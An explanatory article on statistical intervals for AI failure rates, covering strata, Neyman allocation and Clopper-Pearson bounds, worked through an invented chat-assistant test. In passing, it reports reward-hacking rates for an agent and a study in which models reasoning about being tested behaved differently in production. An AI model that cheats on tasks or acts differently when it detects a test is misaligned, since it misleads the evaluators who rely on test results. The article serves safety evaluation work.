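# Estimating a Model's Failure Rate with Intervals When Tests Are Divided into Strata or Subgroups

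## What an interval for a failure rate says

An AI model's failure rate is the probability that it does something it should not on an input drawn in a specified way. Developers estimate this rate by testing the model on many inputs and counting how often it fails, for example by giving instructions for a weapon or deleting a file the user wanted to keep. A model that fails 5 times in 500 tests may have a true rate of 1%, but a model with a true rate of 0.5% or 2% could produce the same count by chance. An interval is a range of rates, computed from the test results, that shows how much the observed rate might differ from the true rate by chance.

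Test programmes often mix several kinds of input, rarely in the proportions users send. Evaluators then have to estimate how high the true failure rate could be, both for each kind of input and overall.

### Trials, strata and subgroups

A trial is one scored unit of testing, which may be a single response, a whole conversation, or one attempt at a task by an agent (a model that acts through software tools). A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether the trial failed. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, and the company runs several trials per task because outputs vary between runs. An agent may succeed in 90% of attempts at one task and 50% of attempts at another. The observed failure rate therefore depends on chance both in which inputs the testers drew and in how the model responded to each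 one.

A failure rate means little unless the reader knows what counts as a failure and what unit the rate is measured over. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful behaviour, publishes rates for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For chemical and biological misuse, it gives the chance that an attacker breaks the model's safeguards within one attempt. For reward hacking, which is cheating to complete an ordinary task, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In a November 2026 report, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon has rates of 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking. Averaging these into a single failure rate for the model would make no sense.

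A stratum is one of several non-overlapping classes of input that the testers define before testing and sample separately. A subgroup is any class of inputs or users for which someone reports a separate rate. Subgroups may overlap, and an analyst may pick them after seeing the results. For example, requests in Portuguese could form a subgroup with members in every stratum, and if teenagers were another subgroup, a teenager's request in Portuguese would belong to both. The deployment mix is the share of real use that falls in each stratum.

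Even if a model's failure rate were known exactly, risk would also depend on exposure, meaning how often people use the model in the relevant way, and severity, meaning how much harm one failure does. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service with a million requests a day produces about a thousand failures daily, while a service with a thousand requests a day produces about one. A thousand incorrect recipe conversions may still do less harm than one usable protocol for growing a pathogen. Developers' documents partly separate these factors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single requests than for Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances, but an improvement in longer conversations about biological weapons. Anthropic classifies the model's biological risk separately, based on what the model is capable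 of.

### An invented data set

The running example is a made-up test of a chat assistant. A trial is one response to one request, and a failure is a response that breaks the developer's written policy. The developer sorts requests into three strata: everyday requests (recipes, spreadsheets, homework), sensitive requests (medicines, legal trouble, self-harm), and adversarial requests, in which the user tries to get past the model's restrictions. For now, suppose the testers drew the requests at random within each stratum, used each request once, and graded every response correctly.

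| Stratum | Deployment weight | Trials | Failures | Observed rate | Weight × observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.90 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Sensitive | 0.09 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 0.09% |
| Adversarial | 0.01 | 500 | 40 | 8% | 0.08% |
| All | 1.00 | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% (pooled) | 0.17% (weighted) |

The raw pooled rate divides all failures by all trials: 45 / 2,000 = 2.25%. The weighted rate multiplies each stratum's observed rate by its share of real use and adds up the products:

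0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0017, or 0.17%.

The pooled rate is about thirteen times the weighted rate, but both are correct. The pooled rate measures how often the model failed on this collection of tests, a quarter of which were adversarial. The weighted rate estimates how often the model would fail on users' actual requests, of which one in a hundred is adversarial. If the testers had run 1,000 adversarial trials instead of 500 and again seen 8% of them fail, the pooled rate would have risen to 85 / 2,500 = 3.4% with no change in the model, while the weighted rate would have stayed at 0.17%.

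A reader who cares about real use should therefore distrust a pooled rate, and some evidence from practice supports this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, most safety tests rely on handwritten, synthetic or deliberately tricky questions, which probe for weaknesses and give a skewed picture of what users type. The researchers instead took real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed significantly between model versions, this simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for standard tests, which is barely better than chance. However, OpenAI was assessing its own method, and a direction is easier to predict than a rate.

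The weighted rate can also mislead. It is reassuringly small, but nearly half of it comes from adversarial requests, which make up 1% of the total. Anyone worried about determined attackers needs the failure rate on those requests alone, which is about 8%.

The overall estimate of 0.17% also doesn't reflect the uncertainty that remains after seeing no failures in 1,000 everyday trials. If the true failure rate on everyday requests were 0.1%, 1,000 trials would still produce no failures about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). Because everyday requests make up 90% of use, that rate would add 0.09 percentage points to the overall rate, raising it from 0.17% to 0.26%.

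### What the 95% refers to

*Statistical Inference* (2016) defines a 95% confidence interval as a random interval, calculated from the sample, that contains the true value with probability 95%. The true failure rate is fixed but unknown. The interval is random because its ends depend on which requests the testers drew and how the model happened to respond.

The sensitive stratum had 5 failures in 500 trials, which a standard method turns into an interval from 0.3% to 2.3%. If 1,000 teams each drew their own 500 sensitive requests, tested the same model and applied the same method, their counts would vary, and so would their intervals. On average, at least 950 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The average share that contain it is the method's coverage. For failure counts, coverage has to be defined as "at least 95%" because counts are whole numbers, and an ordinary method cannot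 achieve exactly 95% at every possible true rate.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval refers only to how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, provided that every assumption behind them holds. A particular interval either contains the true value or does not, so it does not follow that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.3% and 2.3%.

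*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, points out that a procedure can meet the definition of a 95% confidence interval while sometimes producing intervals that almost certainly miss the true value, as long as it does so rarely enough. For example, suppose a procedure ignores the test results and rolls a twenty-sided die. On 1 to 19, it reports that the failure rate lies between 0% and 100%, and on 20, it reports that the rate lies between 99% and 100%. Its coverage is at least 95%, but the second report is clearly wrong for a working chat assistant. Sensible methods avoid this problem because they tie the interval closely to the data, which 95% coverage alone does not require.

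People with statistical training often make the error. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. One of those studies gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six statements about a 95% interval, all false by the usual definition. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. The marking was strict, because it counted as an error agreeing that researchers can be "95% confident" that the true mean is inside the reported range, and statisticians still argue over such wording. But the list also included the statement that there is a 95% probability that the true mean is in that range, and in a Spanish repeat of the survey, about 50 to 80% of first-year students accepted each of the false statements.

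Another mistake is to read the interval as a forecast of the next test's result. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two independent studies of the same quantity have equal, normally distributed errors, the first study's 95% interval contains the second study's estimate only 83% of the time, because the interval doesn't account for the error in the second estimate. If a developer repeats a test and the new estimate falls outside the old interval, the model has not necessarily changed.

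Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the confidence interval in 1934, regarded it as a guide to action. A developer who always acts as if the true failure rate lies inside the 95% interval will be wrong in at most 5% of cases over a long run of valid tests. This guarantee may be useful to a company that tests many models in many ways, but it is less satisfying to someone deciding about a single model.

### Intervals that do carry a probability

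A credible interval lets people make the statement they want to make, that the failure rate has a given probability of lying in a particular range. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which failure rates seemed plausible before the test, and updates it on the data by the rules of probability. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the updated probability. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) recommends credible intervals to anyone who wants to attach a probability to a particular interval.

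A credible interval requires a prior, which describes how plausible the analyst considers each failure rate before seeing the test results. If an analyst treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, 5 failures in 500 sensitive trials give a 95% credible interval from 0.4% to 2.3%. This is almost the same range as the confidence interval, though its meaning is different. Suppose a colleague has a good record from the previous model and adopts a prior worth about 2 failures in 1,000 earlier trials. The same test results now give an interval from 0.2% to 0.9%, which excludes the observed rate of 1%. This prior uses relevant evidence well if the new model resembles the old one, but otherwise it lowers the estimate without justification. The 95% probability is conditional on the prior, so a reader who rejects the prior has no reason to accept the probability.

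### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The intervals so far are two-sided, and a 95% interval of this kind usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A safety decision often needs only the upper end, because the possibility that a model fails less often than estimated is no reason to hold back its release. A one-sided interval allows the whole 5% chance of error at that end. For the sensitive stratum, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.1%, compared with 2.3% for the upper end of the two-sided interval.

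Greenland and colleagues argue that a one-sided question calls for a one-sided analysis, and that the analyst should note the choice because readers expect a two-sided one. The note matters when comparing reports, because the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is typically a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. A developer who switches to a one-sided 95% interval can therefore make a model appear safer only by changing the convention.

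Published safety results often give two-sided intervals. In Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, of August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of requests that violated the company's policies. Its failure rate was therefore 1.24%, with a range from 0.95% to 1.53%. A reader who wants to know how high the failure rate could be would look at the 1.53%, and would then ask which requests the range covers.

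### What the width leaves out

NIST's *New Report*, which introduces its 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same observed score can estimate either. The interval for the wider population is larger because it also accounts for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues that the real interest is in the wider population, which it calls a "question universe". The wider population is plainly the right choice for the invented data set, because the developer wants to know about requests that users have yet to send, and the 2,000 test requests matter only as a sample of them.

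A confidence or credible interval accounts only for the kinds of error included in its statistical model. In the invented example, that is only random sampling error. If a grader missed a third of the failures, or a stratum's test requests were milder than real ones, the observed rate would shift but the interval would not widen. More trials of the same kind would then narrow the interval around the wrong number. *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023) warns that an interval may be narrow only because the background assumptions are faulty, and extends the warning to Bayesian intervals. For this reason, *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (2019) proposes the name "compatibility interval" for a range of values compatible with the data if the assumptions hold. The older name is still in use, but the proposed one better describes the interval a safety team gets from its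 tests.

With AI models, one of these assumptions is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, because a model might be expected to behave better when it recognises a test. Tests can evidently overstate a model's failure rate as well as understate it.

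### What the data set has to answer

Three questions remain open about the invented assistant. The first is how high its overall failure rate could be, since the 0.17% estimate depends on having observed no failures in the stratum that makes up nine-tenths of use. The second is how high the rate could be in each stratum, which matters to a patient asking about medicines or a team defending against attackers, whatever the overall rate. The third, for the developer, is what more testing would change. Another 1,000 everyday trials without a failure would leave the weighted estimate at exactly 0.17% but make a higher overall rate less plausible. Another 1,000 adversarial trials would make the 8% estimate for that stratum much more precise, but they could barely change the overall estimate because the stratum has a weight of 0.01.

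## Choosing the target rate, the strata and the number of trials in each

Before running more tests, the developer of the invented assistant has to decide which failure rate to estimate. The target rate, which statisticians call the estimand, is the exact rate a report sets out to estimate, including its definition of failure, its unit and its population of inputs. The developer must fix the target rate before working out how to divide a limited number of trials between the strata.

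### Fixing the target rate before testing

The definition of failure has to cover borderline cases before testing begins. An assistant may refuse to describe a poison but name its main ingredient, or it may time out before it answers. Suppose two of the five failures in the sensitive stratum were borderline. The observed rate would be 1% under a strict rule and 0.6% under a lenient one, and a developer who chose the rule after reading the responses could pick the one that gave the lower rate.

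The unit matters because a rate per response does not determine the rate per conversation. If each response fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a conversation of ten responses has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one failure. If the failures all fall in the same few conversations, the rate per conversation could be as low as 1%. A developer who wants to report a rate per conversation therefore has to test whole conversations.

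The target rate should also account for the test's settings. Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard confidence intervals ignore variation from prompt wording, temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) and the choice of judge model. Coverage then gets worse as data accumulate, because the interval keeps narrowing around a result specific to one wording and one judge. The developer can either specify these settings in the target rate, which limits the claim to them, or draw them at random for each trial, which makes the target an average over them.

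For an overall rate, the population is usually users' future requests, and the weights are the deployment mix, meaning each stratum's share of those requests. Developers can estimate the mix by sorting a random sample of logged requests into the strata. The weights must use the same unit as the trials. If adversarial conversations make up 1% of conversations but contain three times as many responses as others, they supply about 3% of responses, so their weight should be about 3% when each trial is a single response.

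*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) lists several difficulties with usage weights in software testing: a new product has no record of use, use changes over time, and different customers use the same product differently. It also cites the objection that testers should examine rare inputs for their own sake, since software may break down in unusual situations. These concerns also apply to a chat assistant. Errors in the weights need their own allowance, and a separate rate for the adversarial stratum partly answers the objection about rare inputs.

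Because testers sample each stratum separately, they must be able to sort inputs into strata before they see the model's responses. They therefore cannot use "requests that the model misunderstands" as a stratum, although it could be a useful subgroup when they analyze the results.

### A fixed list of inputs or the population behind it

The developer's claim could be about only the 500 adversarial requests or about a wider population from which they are a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), a report from the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy".

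The interval depends on whether the target is the failure rate on the fixed list of requests or in the wider population. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 40 of the 500 adversarial requests always make the model fail and the other 460 never do. The failure rate on the fixed list is then exactly 8%, and running the list again would produce the same 40 failures. The rate in the wider population remains uncertain, because another 500 requests might have included 30 or 50 that make the model fail.

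Suppose instead that the model fails 8% of the time on every request. It no longer matters which requests the testers drew, so the two rates are equal, and running each request four times would give the developer as much information as running 2,000 different requests once each.

Real tests fall between these cases. Let B be the variance between requests, which measures how much the probability of failure differs from one request to another. Let V be the variance within requests, which measures how inconsistently the model responds to the same request. If the testers run m requests k times each, the variance of the observed failure rate is:

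for the fixed list: V / (m × k)

for the wider population: B / m + V / (m × k)

Extra runs of the same requests shrink only the terms that contain V, so for a claim about the wider population, a new request is always at least as useful as another run of an old one. Repeats make sense when requests are expensive to write, or when the developer wants to know how consistent the model is. They also help more when scores vary more between runs. According to *Reliability*, a chapter published by Stanford's AIMS lab, most models give nearly the same answer each time to questions marked right or wrong, while open-ended work such as essays and code can earn different scores from run to run.

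NIST found that a set of language models scored about 83% on average on two groups of questions, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty of a generalized estimate less for the table questions than for the logic questions. NIST also found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not in the wider population of questions.

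The common formula for a standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. NIST found that this interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's preferred method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates the difficulty of each question and gives a narrower interval, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

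Each request in the invented data set appears once. This is the best way to use 2,000 trials to support a claim about future requests, as long as requests are easy to obtain.

### The weighted estimate and its variance

Write W_h for the weight of stratum h, n_h for the number of trials in it, p_h for its true failure rate and p̂_h for its observed rate. The estimate of the overall rate is the weighted sum from the previous section:

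p̂ = Σ W_h × p̂_h

If the trials are independent, its variance is:

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² × p_h × (1 − p_h) / n_h

The variance of the overall estimate is the sum of the variances of the strata's observed rates, p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h, each multiplied by the square of the stratum's weight. The square root of this sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate over many repetitions of the test.

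To use the formula, the developer needs the true rates. Suppose, as before, that the everyday rate is 0.1% and that the true rates in the other two strata equal the observed ones. The overall rate is then 0.26%, and the standard error of the original test, with its 1,000, 500 and 500 trials, is 0.099 percentage points. The everyday stratum, where the testers saw no failures, contributes 82% of the variance, the sensitive stratum 16% and the adversarial stratum less than 2%.

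If every stratum gets at least one trial and the testers draw inputs at random within each stratum, the weighted estimate is correct on average, and how the developer divides the trials affects only its precision.

### When strata narrow the interval

The obvious alternative to stratifying is to draw 2,000 requests at random from everything users send. The number of adversarial requests would then vary by chance. About 20 would be typical, but 12 or 28 would not be surprising, and the observed failure rate would rise and fall with them. Proportional allocation removes this source of error by giving each stratum its exact share of the trials: 1,800, 180 and 20. The variance falls by

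Σ W_h × (p_h − p)² / n

where p is the overall rate and n the total number of trials. The saving therefore depends on how much the failure rates differ between strata.

Proportional allocation reduces the variance very little when failures are rare. In the invented data set it cuts the variance by 2.6%, even though the adversarial rate is 80 times the everyday rate, because all three rates are close to zero. If a test had two strata of equal weight, with failure rates of 5% and 95%, proportional allocation would cut the variance by 81%.

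This difference matters when reading studies of stratified testing, most of which measure accuracy on tasks where models are often wrong. An early example is *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), in which Fogliato, Patil and colleagues tested an image classifier on many data sets. They predicted how likely the classifier was to be right about each image, using its own confidence or that of a larger model, and grouped images with similar predictions into ten strata. They then compared the results of labelling a small sample in different ways.

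Stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on the CIFAR-10 images and about a fifth as many on a set of car photographs, but it saved no labels on the Dmlab Frames images. The predictions for Dmlab Frames barely separated the images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong, so the strata had similar error rates.

Stratifying by predicted failure, as Fogliato and colleagues suggest, could still help when failures are rare. Suppose a screening model that needs little compute could pick out 5% of everyday requests that account for 80% of everyday failures. Separating those requests from the rest of the everyday stratum, and allocating the 2,000 trials optimally, would cut the variance of the overall estimate by a further 45%. In practice, the developer would have to estimate how well the screening model works from very few failures.

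More strata are not always better. Fogliato and colleagues expect precision to rise with the number of strata under proportional allocation. But in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that five strata worked better on average than two, three or eight on a set of academic questions. They attribute the worse result with eight strata to too few trials in each.

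### Dividing 2,000 trials

Larger savings come from testing some strata more heavily than their share of use. Jerzy Neyman worked out the division that minimises the variance of the weighted estimate. It makes n_h proportional to

W_h × √(p_h × (1 − p_h))

so a stratum gets more trials if it makes up more of real use or if its results vary more. For the invented data set, again assuming an everyday rate of 0.1%, these products are:

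- everyday: 0.90 × 0.0316 = 0.0284
- sensitive: 0.09 × 0.0995 = 0.0090
- adversarial: 0.01 × 0.2713 = 0.0027

They add up to 0.0401, which gives the three strata about 71%, 22% and 7% of the trials, or roughly 1,420, 445 and 135.

| Division of 2,000 trials | Everyday | Sensitive | Adversarial | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from all use | about 1,800 | about 180 | about 20 | 0.114 points | about 6 points |
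| Proportional | 1,800 | 180 | 20 | 0.112 points | 6.1 points |
| Equal | 667 | 667 | 666 | 0.116 points | 1.1 points |
| Original test | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.099 points | 1.2 points |
| Neyman | 1,420 | 445 | 135 | 0.090 points | 2.3 points |

Neyman allocation gives the overall estimate 38% less variance than random sampling, which would need about 3,200 trials to match it. Equal allocation does slightly worse than random sampling because it assigns too few trials to everyday requests.

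The table also shows that proportional allocation gives a small stratum too few trials to estimate its rate well. With 20 adversarial trials and a true rate of 8%, the developer would have a 19% chance of seeing no adversarial failures. Someone who mainly wants the adversarial rate would prefer equal allocation, although it is the worst in the table for estimating the overall rate. No division of the trials is best for every target rate, so the developer has to choose the target first.

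*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) describes the same optimum one trial at a time. Adding a trial to a stratum that already has n_h trials reduces the variance by W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / (n_h × (n_h + 1)). A developer who always adds the next trial where this reduction is largest ends up with Neyman's division. At the original 1,000, 500 and 500 trials, one more everyday trial would reduce the variance about 27 times as much as one more adversarial trial.

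If trials differ in cost, the developer should divide each stratum's product by the square root of its cost per trial. For example, if experts had to write every adversarial request by hand, making those trials cost four times as much as the others, that stratum would get half as many trials, relative to the other strata, as it would if all trials cost the same.

### What happens if the observed zero goes into the formula

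The everyday rate of 0.1% in this calculation was an assumption. If a developer used the observed rate of 0% instead, the product for the everyday stratum would be 0.90 × 0 = 0. The formula would then assign about 1,535 trials to sensitive requests, 465 to adversarial requests and none to everyday requests, which make up 90% of real use.

The same mistake makes the estimate look more precise than it is. A zero in the variance formula removes the everyday stratum's contribution, so the standard error of the original test falls from 0.099 to 0.042 percentage points even though the developer has learned nothing new.

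Fogliato and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. Neyman allocation needs the true variance in each stratum, which they had to estimate from predictions. On Pascal VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs, the method gave too few labels to images the classifier seemed almost certain to get right, although the classifier's results on those images varied considerably. On some tasks, Neyman allocation was less precise than plain random sampling. They therefore recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only where the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that predicted and actual rates agree.

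Morikawa and colleagues simulated a model with error rates from 2% to 35% across five strata, and compared several allocation rules with an "oracle" that used the true variances. One rule estimated the variances from a small pilot sample and used those estimates to divide the remaining trials. Its mean squared error (the average squared distance between estimate and truth) was 4 to 38 times the oracle's, depending on the total number of trials. Another rule kept adding trials wherever its current estimates predicted the largest gain, and its error was 5 to 79 times the oracle's. Equal allocation, which uses no estimates, never had an error more than 1.5 times the oracle's.

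A small pilot in a stratum with a 2% error rate will usually contain no errors. A rule that then estimates the stratum's error rate as zero will assign it few or no further trials. Increasing the total number of trials does not correct this, because the added trials go to other strata. On real data from a classifier of online comments, the error of the one-at-a-time rule was 1.8 times the oracle's after 100 labels and 34 times after 2,000.

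Morikawa and colleagues solve this by replacing each estimated variance with a random draw from the values that are plausible given the data. If a stratum has had few trials, large values are still plausible, so the draw is sometimes large and the stratum gets another trial. This method kept the mean squared error within about 15% of the oracle's in the simulation and within about 8% on the comments.

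Liu and colleagues use a simpler safeguard with language models. A small model answers each test question ten times, and the spread of its answers predicts how difficult the question will be for the larger model under test. The method adds a constant of 0.75 to the estimated standard deviation in every stratum, so that none can be zero, and then allocates expert grading by Neyman's formula. Across four benchmarks, it needed 15 to 28% fewer graded answers than random sampling to reach the same precision. A poor prediction from the small model would make the estimate less precise but not biased.

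In one of their experiments, the mean squared error was 91% of that of random sampling under both equal and proportional allocation. It was 84% under their rule and 83% when the allocation used the true variances. These gains are much smaller than the tenfold savings on images. They also come from questions with definite answers, where errors are common.

The constant would also need to change for a safety test. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no result is at most 0.5, so adding 0.75 moves every allocation towards the proportional one. In the invented data set, it would give about 1,780, 195 and 25 trials, which is almost the same as proportional allocation.

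For the invented assistant, the developer can plan with a plausible rate instead of zero. The result is not very sensitive to the guess because the formula takes a square root. Raising the assumed everyday rate thirtyfold, from 0.01% to 0.3%, less than doubles that stratum's share of the 2,000 trials, from about 870 to about 1,620. The higher rate is close to the maximum that 1,000 trials without a failure leave plausible. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend setting a minimum number of trials for each stratum, because a method that aims only at a precise average may leave too few trials for small groups that matter for safety.

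### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Software engineers argued for years over whether dividing inputs into classes is worthwhile. In partition testing, testers divide the possible inputs into classes and run some tests from each, while in random testing they draw from all inputs at once. Engineers usually compared the two methods by the probability of causing at least one failure. With n random tests and an overall failure rate p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With n_h tests in each class h, where the failure rate is p_h, it is 1 minus the product of (1 − p_h)^n_h over all classes.

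Duran and Ntafos simulated partition and random testing in 1984 and found that partition testing had only a slight advantage, even though it uses knowledge about the program that random testing ignores. Hamlet and Taylor varied the assumptions of that simulation in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) and reported that random testing was always at least 80% as effective. In one typical case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing could take less work overall if the classes were hard to define. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has a real advantage only when testers concentrate on classes where failures are likely, which requires some idea of which classes those are.

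Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, proved that partition testing never does worse than random testing if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests, according to Chen and colleagues. They also showed that a bad partition can do many times worse. Chen and Yu generalised these results in *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (1994), and later proved that proportional allocation is the only rule that never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. This makes it a cautious choice for testers who know nothing about the failures, though Chen and colleagues deny that it is the best choice in general. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) calls some of the earlier conclusions against partition testing incorrect.

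Both sides could be right, as the invented data set shows. If the developer can run only 100 trials and the true failure rates in the strata are 0.1%, 1% and 8%, random draws from all use have a 23% chance of producing at least one failure. Dividing the trials equally between the strata raises the chance to 96%, because about 33 of the requests are then adversarial instead of one. But if the developer is wrong about where the failures are, and the same overall rate of 0.26% comes entirely from everyday requests, the equal division has only a 9% chance of producing a failure, while random draws still have a 23% chance.

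Hamlet and Taylor also distinguished testing to find failures from testing to gain confidence in everyday performance, two purposes that people in the debate often confused. To find failures, testers should choose strange inputs that are likely to cause them. Confidence in everyday performance requires inputs that resemble everyday use, because a program that passes many clever tests may still fail on ordinary inputs.

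Stratified estimation lets one test serve both purposes. The developer can run far more adversarial trials than real use would justify, and the weights correct for this when estimating the overall rate. The invented test does this with 1,000, 500 and 500 trials, which give the overall estimate about 22% more variance than Neyman allocation would. But the standard error for the adversarial rate is about half as large, and the developer can expect about 46 failures to study and repair instead of about 17.

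## Bounding the failure rate in one stratum

Each stratum has n trials, x of which are failures. The developer must work out which true failure rates could plausibly have produced that count. For now, we assume that the trials are independent, as they are in the invented data set. Many real tests reuse prompts or templates, so their intervals need a correction.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the number of failures X follows the binomial distribution:

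P(X = x) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x trials out of n. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson used this distribution to build an interval without approximation. The interval contains every rate that would not make the observed count too surprising.

The sensitive stratum had 5 failures in 500 trials. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of 5 or fewer failures would be only about 0.25%, so 3% is implausibly high. The chance rises as the assumed rate falls, and it reaches 2.5% at a rate of 2.32%, which is the upper end of the interval. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of 5 or more failures is 2.5%, which is 0.33%. In general, the two ends solve these equations:

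upper end: P(X ≤ x) = 0.025

lower end: P(X ≥ x) = 0.025

This interval has at least 95% coverage, whatever the true rate p and n are. The interval lies entirely below p only when the count is so low that, at rate p, a count that low or lower has a probability under 2.5%. All such counts together therefore have a probability under 2.5%. The same argument applies to intervals entirely above p, so the interval misses p at most 5% of the time. For a one-sided upper bound, the developer uses only the first equation and replaces 0.025 with 0.05.

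### No failures in n trials

When x is 0, the equation for the one-sided bound is simple enough to solve by hand. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, so the bound is the rate at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the everyday stratum, this zero-failure bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) = 0.30%.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, for judging a treatment that has not yet harmed any patient. The approximation is always slightly too high, which is safer than too low. With 20 trials it gives 15% instead of 13.9%, and with 1,000 trials the difference is negligible. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence, and 3.7 for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.

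The bound depends heavily on the count being exactly zero. A single failure in the 1,000 everyday trials would have raised it from 0.30% to 0.47%, so a developer who dismisses that failure as a grading mistake lowers the bound by more than a third.

### The Wald, Wilson and Jeffreys intervals

Most published evaluations use simpler formulas. The Wald interval takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

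p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed.

The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from the observed rate. It contains every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Solving this for p, with z = 1.96, gives

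(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that this interval is centred on the failure rate after adding about four imaginary trials to the real ones, half of them failures. The added trials keep the interval from shrinking to zero width when the real trials contain no failures.

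The 95% Jeffreys interval is a credible interval. For x failures in n tests, it runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½. The ½ terms come from the prior, which has the weight of one test, counted as half a failure and half a success. When x is 0, analysts usually set the lower end to 0.

| Method | Everyday, 0 in 1,000 | Sensitive, 5 in 500 | Adversarial, 40 in 500 |
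|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.13% to 1.87% | 5.6% to 10.4% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.25% | 0.38% to 2.18% | 5.9% to 10.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.38% | 0.43% to 2.32% | 5.9% to 10.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.37% | 0.33% to 2.32% | 5.8% to 10.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | up to 0.30% | up to 2.09% | up to 10.3% |

The choice of method matters a great deal when a stratum has no failures, though it hardly matters with 40. The Wald interval for the everyday stratum has zero width because its formula, like the variance formula for the overall rate, uses the observed 0% as the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval is instead based on how often other rates would produce the same result. A true rate of 0.2% would produce no failures in 1,000 trials 13.5% of the time, so the interval includes it.

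The Wald interval also misbehaves when there are a few failures. With one, two or three failures in 500 trials, its lower end is a negative rate. Worse, it tends to be too low. Suppose the true rate in the sensitive stratum is exactly 1%. The binomial distribution then gives the chance of each possible count, and so the chance that each method's 95% interval is right:

| Method | Contains the true rate | Entirely below it | Entirely above it |
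|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 87.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Jeffreys | 92.9% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Wilson | 96.2% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

An interval entirely below the true failure rate makes the model look safer than it is. This happens with about one in eight Wald intervals, when it should happen with about one in forty.

### Simulated tests of language models

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well such intervals work on small evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This made 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated the whole process five times.

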